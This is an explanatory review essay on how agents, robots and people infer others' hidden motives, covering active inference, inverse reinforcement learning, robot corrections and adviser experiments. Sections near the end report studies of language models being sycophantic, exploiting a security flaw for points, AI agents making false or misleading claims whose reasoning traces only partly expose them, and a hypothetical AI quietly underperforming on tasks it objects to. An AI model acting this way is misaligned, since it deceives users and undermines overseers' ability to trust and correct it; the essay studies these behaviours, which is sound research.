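An agent that is wrong about its partner's goal could also misjudge its own position. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) put two agents on a ring of 60 cells in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*. Each agent has a private food source, and they share a third. Neither knows its own position, but each sees exactly how far away the other is and how it moves. Each also knows where the other wants to go. If the partner stops moving, it has probably reached one of its targets, and the agent can use the distance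 between them to work out its own position.

This helps an agent with weak senses. But if the agent had the wrong list of its partner's targets, it would misjudge the partner's position and therefore its own. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a similar danger, in which an agent with weak senses follows a partner that is overconfident about where it is going.

Vasil and colleagues propose that people fill in what they don't know about others by assuming that other minds resemble their own. They argue that people communicate largely to gather evidence for this assumption, which is partly self-fulfilling because communication makes people's minds more alike. Their paper is a narrative review and includes no simulation. If they are right, people would be poorly protected against a manipulator, who can easily supply signs of agreement.

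### Partners whose goals the agent has to learn

No one appears to have published an active-inference simulation that deliberately leaves a partner's true goal out of the agent's model and then measures what the agent comes to believe. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest. Its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and infer how inclined a partner is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistently it acts, and how much it cares about the agent's payoff. The last is a weight $\lambda$ that ranges from 0, for a partner that cares only about itself, to 1, for one that cares only about the other player.

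This scale does not include spite. Albarracin and colleagues separately simulated pairs of purely spiteful players, who valued each other's losses, and found that both defected in 100% of rounds. Purely selfish pairs did so in 99.9%. An agent whose hypotheses did not include spite could therefore mistake a spiteful partner for a selfish one and still predict its moves almost perfectly. The mistake would show only in a different game, for example one where a player could give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's.

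The study also includes a simpler agent that does not learn about its partner. According to the published formula, it predicts the partner's choices from the partner's own payoffs alone, which leaves out the true motive of a partner who cares about others. In one comparison, the agent's $\lambda$ was 0.4 and the partner's was 0.7. The two cooperated in 46.9% of rounds when the agent used the simpler method and in 52.8% when it learned about its partner.

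This gap is hard to attribute to the missing motive, because the agent didn't behave as the formula implies it should. If the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability $q$, then at $\lambda = 0.4$ it values cooperating by $1-q$ more than defecting. The formula implies that the agent should expect defection, because defecting always gives the partner a higher payoff. The agent should then cooperate most of the time, but it cooperated only about half the time. This looks more like an agent that expected cooperation, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of leaving out a motive.

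*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) describes an agent that learns about its partner without a list of possible motives. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which chance flips each player's intended action with a known probability. It infers whether its partner meant to cooperate, and uses counts to learn how the partner's intentions depend on the previous round. It can learn any rule of this form, whatever the motive behind it, but it can't represent a partner who cooperates for 50 rounds in order to defect in round 51.

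Suppose the flip probability is 10% and the agent expects its partner to intend cooperation 95% of the time. After seeing a defection, the agent is still 68% sure that the partner meant to cooperate. This is the right conclusion if the partner really does intend to defect in 5% of rounds. Unlike the client who mistook a steady bias for extra variance, $s^2+b^2$, this agent knows how much noise to expect, and would recognise a higher rate of defection as intentional. But if a partner saved its deliberate defections for the most valuable rounds, the agent would think each one was probably an accident. Mahadew and Shock's game does not test this, because the stakes are the same in every round.

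Against a tit-for-tat partner, the agent did better than one that treats every action as intended, except at the highest noise level. When two such agents played each other, cooperation fell sharply to about 25% of rounds as the flip probability rose from 10% to 15%. Each began to read accidents as hostility and retaliated, so the other then faced real hostility.

### Pruning a model

An agent could also revise its list of hypotheses. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an engineer specifies the generative model and the agent at most chooses among candidate versions. For example, a robot footballer might decide whether its model of a ball in flight should include wind.

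A common method for making such choices is *Bayesian model reduction*. The agent first learns with a flexible *full* model. It then asks how well a *reduced* model, with some possibilities removed or made less likely, would have explained the same data. It doesn't have to learn again from scratch, because for parameters $\theta$

$$\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{reduced})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{full})} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{full posterior}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{reduced}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{full}}(\theta)}\right].$$

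Suppose a client's full model is that the adviser recommends A at some fixed rate, with all rates equally likely at first. The reduced model is that he chooses by tossing a fair coin. If he recommends A on five visits out of ten, the ratio is 2.7, which favours the reduced model. If he recommends A on eight of the ten, the ratio is 0.48, and the client should keep the full model.

The formula divides by the full model's prior, so it works only for possibilities that the full model gave nonzero probability. If the full model has no variable for commissions, the client can't reach the commission hypothesis by pruning that model.

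### The three-ball task

In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) combine model reduction with a search for informative evidence. Their agent faces three balls, each red, green or blue, and can look at only one at a time. It then names a colour and learns whether it was correct. It has to discover the rule that determines the correct colour, which depends on the centre ball. If the centre ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the left ball's colour, and if it is blue, the right ball's colour.

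The three balls can have 27 combinations of colours. If a rule could link each combination to any of the three positions, there would be $3^{27}$ rules, or about 7.6 trillion. Friston and colleagues cut this to 81, including the true rule, by assuming that the colour of a single ball always determines which position matters. Any of the three balls could play this role, and there are $3^3 = 27$ ways to link its colours to positions. (Two of the 81 rules are duplicates.)

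The agent chooses where to look and what to answer partly by how well the result should distinguish between the remaining rules. It adopts a rule once the log odds for that rule against all the others combined exceed 16 nats, or odds of nearly nine million to one. This happened on trial 18 in one run, and over 64 games the agent most often needed about 14 trials. When Friston and colleagues removed the incentive to learn about rules and parameters, the average number of trials needed rose from 19.4 to 28.5. When they removed every incentive to seek information, the agent failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half of the games.

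In one of the 64 games, the agent adopted a wrong rule after six trials. At such a strict threshold, this should happen less than once in 100,000 games if the calculations are exactly Bayesian and the true rule is on the list, so the method's approximate scores seem to overstate the evidence. The threshold would be even less reliable if the true rule were missing, because it only compares the listed rules with one another. By Berk's reasoning, a false rule could pass it just by fitting better than the other 80.

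A program generates the 81 rules from the structure of the task, so it can discover a rule that nobody wrote down individually. But every rule has a form the researchers chose. A similar program could generate hypotheses such as "the adviser favours whichever product has the highest $X$" for every variable $X$ in the client's records. That program would find the commission only if the records included commissions. Friston and colleagues call the choice of models to consider an outstanding issue.

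### Adding a hidden state

Models can also grow. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes adding hidden states when the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity, and giving an agent spare states to use for something unfamiliar. *Supervised structure learning* (2023) contrasts pruning with building a model from the bottom up. *From pixels to planning* (2024) uses a version of this bottom-up approach in which the agent adds a new hidden cause for an observation only if doing so lowers expected free energy.

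These methods could help a client whose adviser lies only when the stakes are high. Suppose the advice was good on all 90 small investments and bad on all 10 large ones. A model with one unknown error rate and a uniform prior gives this record a log probability of about −35. A model with a separate rate for each size gives it about −7. The difference of 28 nats easily justifies the extra complexity, but the client can fit the second model only if they recorded the size of each investment.

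The new state would come without an explanation. The client could label it "large investments" and learn that the advice is bad there, without learning that the adviser wants commissions. This would be enough to avoid similar bad recommendations, but the client would keep expecting bad advice there even after a ban on commissions.

The model also grows only if there is some evidence that it fits badly. Growth, like the ℵ-mechanism's anomaly tests, would therefore not help against a manipulator whose behaviour looked typical of a type already on the list.

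## Inferring goals from behaviour: robots and language models

Shah and Pashea's agent chose among four types of partner, and the agent in the three-ball task chose among 81 rules. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, can start with a far longer list of every goal that can be described in the setting, so the true motive is very unlikely to be missing. But the learner still has to assume how goals produce behaviour, and a small mistake in that assumption can make it infer a goal very different from the true one.

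### From rewards to actions and back

A goal here is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step the agent might take. The agent chooses a strategy, or *policy*, to maximise the discounted total of these numbers.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two functions. The true link $g$ turns the agent's real reward function $R^*$ into behaviour. The learner assumes a link $f$, watches the behaviour for as long as it likes, and settles on a reward function $\hat R$ that satisfies

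$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*).$$

If $f$ and $g$ differ, the learner's model is misspecified, even if $R^*$ is on its list. A client who suspects a commission makes this kind of mistake by assuming that an adviser on commission always recommends the product that pays it.

Most programs use one of three links. The simplest assumes that the agent always acts optimally. *Boltzmann rationality* assumes that it usually does, and chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

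$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action, much as policy precision does in active inference. The third link, *maximal causal entropy*, assumes that the agent values some randomness in its choices as well as reward.

Suppose an adviser recommends product B over product A on 80% of visits. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 1$ infers that recommending B is worth $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ more to him than recommending A. With $\beta = 2$, the inferred difference is 0.69. Either way, the learner infers that he prefers to recommend B.

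A learner built only to copy an expert doesn't need to identify the expert's real goal, as long as the goal it infers produces the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate focus on learners meant to identify someone's real goal.

### Bad motives and bad judgement

Suppose B was the worse product for the client on nearly all of those visits. A competent adviser who wants commissions could behave like this, and so could a well-meaning adviser who is reliably wrong about what suits the client. For a single choice, changing the sign of both $\beta$ and the reward in the formula leaves every probability the same, so an agent that reliably picks what it likes least looks just like an agent with the opposite tastes that reliably picks what it likes best.

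Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) generalised this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. If we know neither an agent's goal nor how its goals lead to actions, any goal can fit any behaviour, given a suitable form of irrationality. The agent might even have no goal and be following a habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest combination of goal and link does not solve the problem. Flipping the signs of both adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so the wrong combinations are about as simple as any others. The true description of a person, including their particular mistakes, is probably much longer.

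An agent with reversed goals and reversed judgement acts like the original in every situation, so no situation can separate the two motives. The client needs evidence other than the adviser's choices, such as his payslip, or an assumption that people who sell financial products usually understand them. Watching the adviser invest his own money would also help, because the client can be fairly sure what he wants in that case and can therefore measure his judgement.

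### Which wrong assumptions do harm

A learner has to assume some link between an agent's goals and its behaviour, so Skalse and Abate asked which errors in that assumption are harmless. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

Boltzmann rationality does fairly well by the weaker standard. The learner still gets the best policies right if the real agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities. By the stronger standard, only errors about $\beta$ are harmless. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, so the learner gets the scale of the rewards wrong but not their order. By the same standard, maximal causal entropy likewise tolerates only a wrong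 weight on randomness. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error at all.

So a client who misjudges how careless the adviser is can still learn what the adviser wants. Unlike the clients who mistook a bias for carelessness, this client is free to revise their beliefs about the adviser's motive. Those clients were certain that the adviser was honest, so they could adjust only their estimate of his carelessness.

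Errors in the discount factor or in the model of how actions affect the world do much more harm. Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that none of the standard links tolerates either error. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to a nearly correct goal, although they had previously expected that it would. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if both rank all policies alike, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the true one, the inferred goal can be about 0.5 or further from the true goal, unless actions make no difference to what happens next.

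A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent can either decline a deal and get nothing, or accept it and go through two steps. The first step is worth −90.5 to the agent. The second is worth 100 before it is discounted by a factor of 0.91, so accepting is worth $-90.5 + 0.91 \times 100 = 0.5$.

Suppose an agent can accept a reward of −90.5 now followed by a reward of 100 one step later. An observer sees how often the agent accepts but not the rewards, and assumes a discount factor of 0.90. The true rewards would then make accepting worth −0.5, so the observer rules them out. The opposite rewards, 90.5 now and −100 later, fit perfectly because $90.5 - 0.90 \times 100 = 0.5$. The observer can therefore mistake an agent who accepts a loss now for a later benefit for one who takes a benefit now and a loss later. If the observer then arranged just one of the steps as a favour, it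 would choose the one worth −90.5 to the agent over the one worth 100.

Economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary by much more than one percentage point. But the theorem describes a worst case. Rewards of −89.5 and 100, which are nearly right, would also fit the observer's data. The size of the observer's error depends on which of the fitting goals it prefers, so a sensible prior could prevent much of the error. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the list of reward functions, though the list must still include the true one. For instance, if only one step can carry a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. But that restriction would rule out the agent in the example, who cares about two steps.

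A wrong model of the world can cause the same kind of reversal. Suppose a robot moves on a slippery grid, where an attempt to go right takes it straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Under one possible goal, each of these three moves earns 1 point. Under another, the straight move loses 1 point and each diagonal move earns 2. Both average 1 point per attempt, so a robot with either goal will try to go right. An observer who doesn't know the grid is slippery will conclude that the robot likes to go straight right, even if it has the second goal and that is the move it would most like to avoid.

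Skalse and Abate also showed that small errors in observing behaviour can lead to large errors about the goal. An agent that is almost indifferent between A and B might choose A 50.1% of the time if it slightly prefers A and 49.9% if it slightly prefers B. The two goals are opposites, but telling them apart would take a very long record of choices. Ruling out goals with small rewards does not solve the problem, because an agent can receive a large reward at every step whatever it does and still be almost indifferent between its actions. These errors matter less than their size suggests, because the distance measure ignores how much the agent cares. A nearly indifferent agent loses very little if its preferences are inferred backwards.

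Even a learner that assumes the right link between goals and behaviour can go wrong if actions start to have different effects. Skalse and Abate found that none of the standard links guarantees that the learner will then find the best policy.

### Corrections a robot cannot represent

Engineers usually limit the reward functions a robot can consider. They choose a few features, such as the robot's distance from the table, and the robot learns how much weight a person puts on each. If the person cares about something else, their true reward function is outside the robot's hypothesis space.

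Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this with a robot arm that carried a cup while a person stood nearby. The person could push the arm as it moved, and the robot treated each push as a correction to its goal. Let $\Phi_R$ be the total of each feature along the path the robot had planned and $\Phi_H$ the total along the path after the push. The robot changed its weights $\theta$, which say how costly each feature is, by the rule

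$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,(\Phi_H - \Phi_R),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning.

Suppose a woman wants the arm to stay further away from her, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. She pushes the arm away and accidentally lowers it too. If the total height along the path falls by 2 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty on height rises by 0.2. The robot wrongly infers that she wants the cup closer to the table. It will move lower for the rest of the task and may still come too close to her.

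Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the push would still shift a Bayesian robot's belief towards lower paths.

Bobu and colleagues therefore had the robot check whether a push made sense under any of its hypotheses. They assumed that people don't push harder than they need to. The robot works out the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed its known features by the same amount, compares it with the actual push $u$, and computes

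$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of joints, seven for this arm. If the squared effort was 10 and 9 would have been enough, $\hat\beta$ is 3.5. If 1 would have been enough, it is only about 0.4. A sideways push is a very inefficient way to lower an arm, so a low value suggests that the person was correcting something the robot doesn't know about. The robot then changes its weights by less, and if it is certain that the push was irrelevant, it doesn't change them at all.

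To test the measure, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup. Each person pushed once per run, and the robot recorded the push without learning from it. The researchers then computed $\hat\beta$ as if the robot's model included only some of the features. It was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting ($p = 0.0017$), and close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the modelled features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have inferred false preferences. In a further study, people worked with a robot that was learning, and the method reduced this unintended learning.

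Like the ℵ-mechanism, this method tests whether any hypothesis fits well, but its response when none does is much milder: the robot just keeps its old beliefs. This suits a well-meaning partner, and a false alarm does little harm. But the robot will also ignore a clumsy person who is correcting something it does know about, and it never finds out what the woman wanted, so she has to keep pushing it away. The test would also not stop a manipulator, who could teach the robot a false preference with efficient pushes.

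Bobu and colleagues present their method as a complement to richer models. Some human actions will have motives that the model leaves out, however many features engineers add.

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) and found that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic. Suppose an adviser likes product A best and B second, but A has sold out, so he recommends B. A client who thinks A was available wrongly concludes that he prefers B to A. The opposite mistake does less harm. If A was available and the adviser passed it over for B, a client who has never heard of A misses the chance to learn about A but doesn't come to believe anything false about it.

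### A language model learning what earns approval

Language models also learn from people's reactions, and one common result is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. *Epistemic Traps* uses the theory of Berk–Nash rationalizability to explain sycophancy as the behaviour of a learner that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy.

In the simplest version, a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree with it or correct it. The user approves of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of a correction with probability $p_H$. The model's objective is approval. It assumes that agreement earns approval with some unknown probability $\theta$ and that a correction earns it with probability $1-\theta$. It can therefore represent the user correctly only if $p_S + p_H = 1$, which rules out a user who usually approves of both.

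If the model agrees on a share $\pi$ of occasions, the best-fitting value is

$$\theta^* = \pi\,p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H).$$

The model agrees with the user if this is above one half and corrects them if it is below. A learner that knew both probabilities would choose the higher one. The table compares the two.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Learner with one parameter | Learner that knows both |
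|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Agrees | Agrees |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Keeps doing what it started with | Corrects |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Switches back and forth | Corrects |

In the third row, a model that always agrees gets 60% approval and estimates that corrections would get only 40%. Corrections would get 90%, but the model never tries one. In the last row, agreeing usually fails, so the model estimates that corrections usually work. When it switches to corrections, they usually fail too, and it switches back.

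The theory explains how sycophancy can survive when honesty would get more approval. It isn't needed to explain the first row, where agreement gets more approval and a learner with a perfect model would be just as sycophantic. If human raters often prefer agreement, as the researchers suggest, much real sycophancy may belong in that row, where the remedy is to change what people reward.

The researchers tested six models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families. In each trial, the model saw questions such as "I think the earth is flat, right?" and had to reply AGREE or CORRECT. It then earned a point at random, with probabilities $p_S$ and $p_H$ that the researchers varied over a ten-by-ten grid. They prompted the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and showed it its ten most recent choices and scores. They ran ten 50-step trials at each point on the grid.

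The results matched the four rows of the table. The models almost always corrected the user when only corrections usually earned a point, and almost always agreed when only agreement did. When both usually earned a point, the results varied widely between trials. The models switched most often when neither usually earned a point.

This is weaker support for the theory than it may appear. The researchers assumed that the models held the one-parameter belief without testing whether they did. A much simpler rule predicts the same four patterns: repeat an action as long as it succeeds more than half the time, and otherwise switch. This rule requires no belief about how the two actions relate. A learner with a correct model could also get stuck in the third row if it never tried the other action. A better test would show a model only how often agreement earns approval, then ask it how often a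 correction would. If the model saw agreement earn approval 60% of the time, the theory predicts it would answer 40%.

The models also learned only from the history in their prompts, with their parameters fixed, whereas the theory is about habits that form during training, when parameters change.

A second experiment, on deception, let a model either report a security flaw for a sure 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 points if it went undetected and losing 100 if the security system caught it. Exploiting the flaw gives a higher average score only if the risk of being caught is below 45%. The researchers used instructions to give the models different beliefs about this risk. Models told that it was under 10% exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when the system always caught them. Models told that it was over 90% almost never did, even when there was no risk. A third group, told to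 estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%, exploited the flaw less often as the risk rose, but often still did so to some extent when the risk was above 45%.

In the theory, a learner that can only consider risks up to 10% settles on 10% when the true risk is 100%, because that is the closest value available, and it keeps exploiting the flaw. But the instructions also told the first group that they rarely updated their estimate, "even after failures", so the experiment mainly shows that the models followed their instructions.

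The researchers propose making AI systems safe by leaving out the beliefs that would justify harmful actions, so that a system could never rate deception as low-risk. This would deliberately misspecify the system's model. It could work where designers know in advance which mistakes are harmless, but the system would keep making those mistakes whatever the evidence.

### Hidden motives between AI agents

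Language models can also be senders with a motive to hide. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which AI agents divided up work on behalf of four employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had told friends in private messages that they refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because of repeated harassment. Their agents could read these messages but had instructions not to reveal anything private. Only one of the two tasks required Alice or Carol to work with Bob. Another agent chaired the discussion and asked for "the actual obstacle" whenever someone turned down a task.

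The main experiment had 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, run on seven open-weight models. Of these agents, 135 tried to avoid Bob. No one told the agents to lie, but 41 of the 135 made false claims, for example that Alice was especially well prepared for the other task, when she had written privately that she was not. Another 66 said only true things but presented a minor consideration as the real reason. The remaining 28 did neither, mostly by declining to explain.

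To a colleague who didn't know about the harassment, such an agent would seem to prefer certain tasks or have a scheduling problem. Checking individual statements often would not have helped, because only 8 of the 41 false claims were entirely invented. Most were conclusions based on something true, such as a past project, but contradicted by other evidence.

Taraz and colleagues found that some agents did doubt one another's stated motives in their private reasoning, and they describe runs in which working out the other's strategy led two agents to cooperate. In another version of the experiment, Alice and Carol had already told each other that they would not work with Bob, so their agents could know each other's motives. In 105 runs, Alice's agent read those messages and then wrote to Carol's agent. In 74 of these runs, at least one agent made a cooperative gesture, such as backing the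 other's refusal or suggesting that they go to the manager together. In 26 others, the agents only pressed each other to take the task with Bob. Knowing a colleague's true motive made cooperation possible, but some agents ignored it because they treated protecting their own employee as their only duty.

How the chair asked for reasons also mattered. Its question listed possible obstacles, including the true motive: "a scheduling issue, workload, a colleague, the task, something else?" Taraz and colleagues read the reasoning of 38 agents that had revealed the problem with Bob or their employee's lack of preparation. Of the 14 that had seen this question, 10 treated it as permission to name a colleague as the obstacle. Because the sample includes only agents that disclosed something, it can't show how often such a question leads to disclosure.

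Reading an agent's reasoning can expose a false claim, but not reliably. Of the 41 agents that made one, 20 first acknowledged in their reasoning that it was false, and 18 of these then argued themselves out of the doubt. In a separate test with five models and stricter confidentiality rules, adding an instruction never to lie barely changed the number of agents making false claims, which was 28 out of 100 with the instruction and 30 without it. But the number that made one without acknowledging in their reasoning that it was false rose from 9 to 16. Taraz and colleagues call this a small effect. If it is real, the instruction made false claims harder to detect.

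### Comparing matched situations

In one experiment in the study, a colleague called George asked to meet Alice at 4 p.m., the only time Bob could hold the first meeting for his task. Alice's agent could use George's request as an excuse by accepting it and then truthfully saying that she was busy.

In 28 of 70 runs, the agent gave this appointment as a reason for refusing the task and presented it as fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in 8 of its 10 runs. A reader couldn't tell from any one of these conversations that the excuse is misleading, since the appointment is real and people do have scheduling conflicts. Taraz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without Alice's wish to avoid Bob, and found that this wish was why the agents had treated the appointment as fixed. Without it, her agent took the task in all 62 runs, and in 58 of them it asked George to move the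 meeting or turned down his 4 p.m. slot.

The colleagues in the simulation could not have run this comparison, but they could have asked a similar question. The researchers could read the agent's full reasoning for 14 of the runs with the excuse. In all 14, the agent named Bob as the real reason, and in 13 it was willing to move George's meeting for the other task but not for Bob's. A colleague might have discovered this difference by asking whether Alice could be free at 4 p.m. for the other task.

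Good behaviour in one situation did not reliably predict good behaviour in another. In the main experiment, 11 of the 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents made no deceptive statement, so a colleague who had watched only those runs might have trusted the model's explanation about George. The stricter confidentiality rules in the excuse experiment may explain part of the difference.

A hidden motive can also show up as poor work. Suppose an AI model objects to a project and quietly completes only 30% of its coding tasks. Someone who saw only that completion rate could easily attribute it to the difficulty of the tasks. If the model completed 45% of equally hard tasks for another project, difficulty would no longer explain the lower rate.

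## Experiments and field data on people facing biased advisers

Researchers can't observe which motives a person considers, so they infer them from behaviour. A client who follows slanted advice too closely may never have thought of the adviser's commission, or may know about it and correct for it too little. One way to find out which is to tell the client about the commission. If the client's only mistake was not considering it, telling them should lower their trust to the right level.

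### Receivers who know the sender's incentive

In one group of experiments, which test Crawford and Sobel's 1982 theory of advice, the client knows the adviser's incentive from the start. Suppose only the adviser sees a product's worth, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The client wants an accurate estimate, the adviser wants the client's estimate to be 10 too high, and both know this. The client can't trust an exact figure, because the client would subtract 10, the adviser would add another 10, and so on.

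In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser says "low" if the product is worth less than 30 and "high" otherwise. The client then estimates its value at 15 after "low" and 65 after "high". If the product is worth exactly 30, the adviser would like an estimate of 40, which is halfway between the two, so he gains nothing by switching messages.

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested the theory in the laboratory. Senders passed on less information when their interests were further from the receivers', as the theory predicts. But senders revealed more, and receivers relied more on their messages, than the most informative equilibrium predicts. The receivers knew the sender's incentive, so their trust can't be explained by a motive missing from their model.

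The extra trust may not have been a mistake. If senders are more honest than the theory predicts, receivers should trust them more, and both sides' average payoffs were very close to the predicted ones. A reanalysis of the data, *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game*, gives better evidence of error. In equilibrium, senders can't systematically fool receivers, so the receivers' average choice should equal the one they would have made without any message. The client in the example estimates 15 on 30% of visits and 65 on the other 70%, which averages 50. In every version of the experiment, the receivers' average choice differed from the one predicted for receivers without a message.

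The difficulty of the reasoning may partly explain this. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese participants in a game with five possible states, and sorted the participants by how many steps ahead they seemed to reason. In a simpler game with three states, behaviour was closer to equilibrium. The sender had an incentive to exaggerate in both games, so the difference suggests that some people know the motive but struggle to work out its consequences.

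Senders in these experiments often add some amount to the true number, according to *numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*. A receiver who knew the amount could subtract it. Most of the experiments allow only messages that directly state a value, but a real adviser can also mislead with words, which would make the bias harder to correct for.

### When disclosure is not enough

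Regulators often require advisers to disclose conflicts of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can backfire. People generally didn't discount biased advice enough, even after a disclosure. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisers felt morally free to exaggerate and had a strategic reason to.

For example, suppose a product is worth 100. Before the disclosure, the adviser says it is worth 110 and the client believes him. After the disclosure, the adviser expects the client to discount his advice, so he says 130. The client does allow for the disclosure, but subtracts only 10. His new estimate of 120 is further from the truth than his earlier estimate of 110.

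These people had been told the motive, so a missing motive can't be the whole problem. They may have corrected too little because they doubted that the conflict affected this particular adviser, or because they accepted that it did but underestimated the effect. To apply Bayes' rule to "he earns a commission", a client has to know how likely an adviser on commission is to make each recommendation, and a disclosure doesn't include this.

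*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a later set of studies, offers some support for the second explanation. Disclosure backfired when people discounted the advice too little, and one remedy was to show them biased and unbiased advice side by side. The comparison shows how large the distortion is, which disclosure alone does not, but it might also just make people pay more attention to the adviser's conflict of interest.

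Other experiments have found that disclosing a conflict of interest helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments apply poorly to real life because they make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They still consider disclosed conflicts dangerous in settings such as medicine.

### Detecting lies from payoffs

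People do take a sender's motive into account when a game makes it obvious that the sender might lie. In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022), 212 students played 100 rounds against a computer they believed was a person, alternating between sender and receiver. The sender drew ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reported how many were red. The receiver could accept the report or reject it as a lie.

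In one condition, an accepted report earned the sender a point for each red marble reported and the receiver a point for each blue one. In the other, the colours were reversed. If the receiver rejected a lie, the receiver gained 5 points and the sender lost 5. If the receiver rejected a true report, the receiver lost 5 points. The researchers also varied the share of red marbles in the box, which both players could see. The table compares the number of red marbles in the report that receivers were most likely to accept with the number in the most typical draw.

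| Red marbles in the box | Most typical draw | Sender gains from red | Sender gains from blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 8 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

Receivers were more suspicious of reports that favoured the sender, as the theory predicts. They also took the contents of the box into account, but less than they could have. The typical draw rises by 6 marbles from the first row to the last, while the most acceptable report rises by only about 2.

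However, the payoffs may have influenced receivers directly, without any thought about the sender's motive. Participants were trying to beat their opponent by as many points as possible. When the sender gains from red, rejecting a report of $k$ red marbles improves the receiver's expected margin if the probability of a lie is above $5/(5+2k)$. This threshold is 20% for a report of ten and 71% for a report of one. A receiver who thought every report equally likely to be a lie would still have good reason to reject high reports more often. The results show that receivers responded to the payoffs, but not how much of that response came from thinking about the sender's motive.

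The lies contained information about the truth, because senders' false reports rose on average by about a third of a marble for every extra red marble they had drawn. Oey and Vul (2022), in *Inferring truth from lies*, propose that people can use this kind of pattern to infer the truth from a lie.

In a second experiment with 258 students, the sender saw the whole box and the receiver saw only part of it through a window. Senders adapted their lies to what the receiver could see, even when they knew that view was misleading. When asked what mix of marbles the sender believed was in the box, receivers gave the same answers as for their own beliefs, although they had alternated roles and had seen as senders that the window could mislead. This fits the proposal by Vasil and colleagues that people assume other minds resemble their own. These receivers knew the sender's motive but seem to have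 overlooked the sender's extra knowledge.

### An adviser with changing incentives

Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, studied an intermediate case, where receivers knew that the adviser had a motive but not what it was. They put 32 men into 16 pairs, each with a player and an adviser. On each of 192 trials, the player predicted whether blue or green would win a lottery. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which gave one colour a 55, 65 or 75% chance of winning. The adviser had better information, which was correct 80% of the time, and recommended a colour by holding up a blue or green card.

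The player gained a point for each correct prediction and lost one for each mistake. The adviser earned his largest bonus if the player finished with 35 to 50 points, and a smaller one for 95 to 110. The player's own targets were scores above 65 and above 115. The adviser therefore had reason to help at first, mislead the player once the score reached 35, and help again if it passed 50. The researchers told the player that the adviser had undisclosed incentives and that the adviser's intentions might change.

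Nine of the 16 advisers followed roughly this plan, which begins like the strategy of Sobel's reputation-building sender. By trial 80, one of their players expected accurate advice about 90% of the time. His adviser began to mislead him shortly afterward, and he noticed the change and adjusted. On average, players predicted correctly on 73% of trials, compared with about 65% for someone who always followed the chart.

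Diaconescu and colleagues fitted 12 models to the players' choices. The best one had a posterior probability of 0.78, and none of the others exceeded 0.05. In this model, the player combines the chart with the advice and tracks both how accurate the advice tends to be and how quickly that accuracy is changing. The researchers call this rate of change the volatility of the adviser's intentions. When volatility seems high, the player's choices become less consistent.

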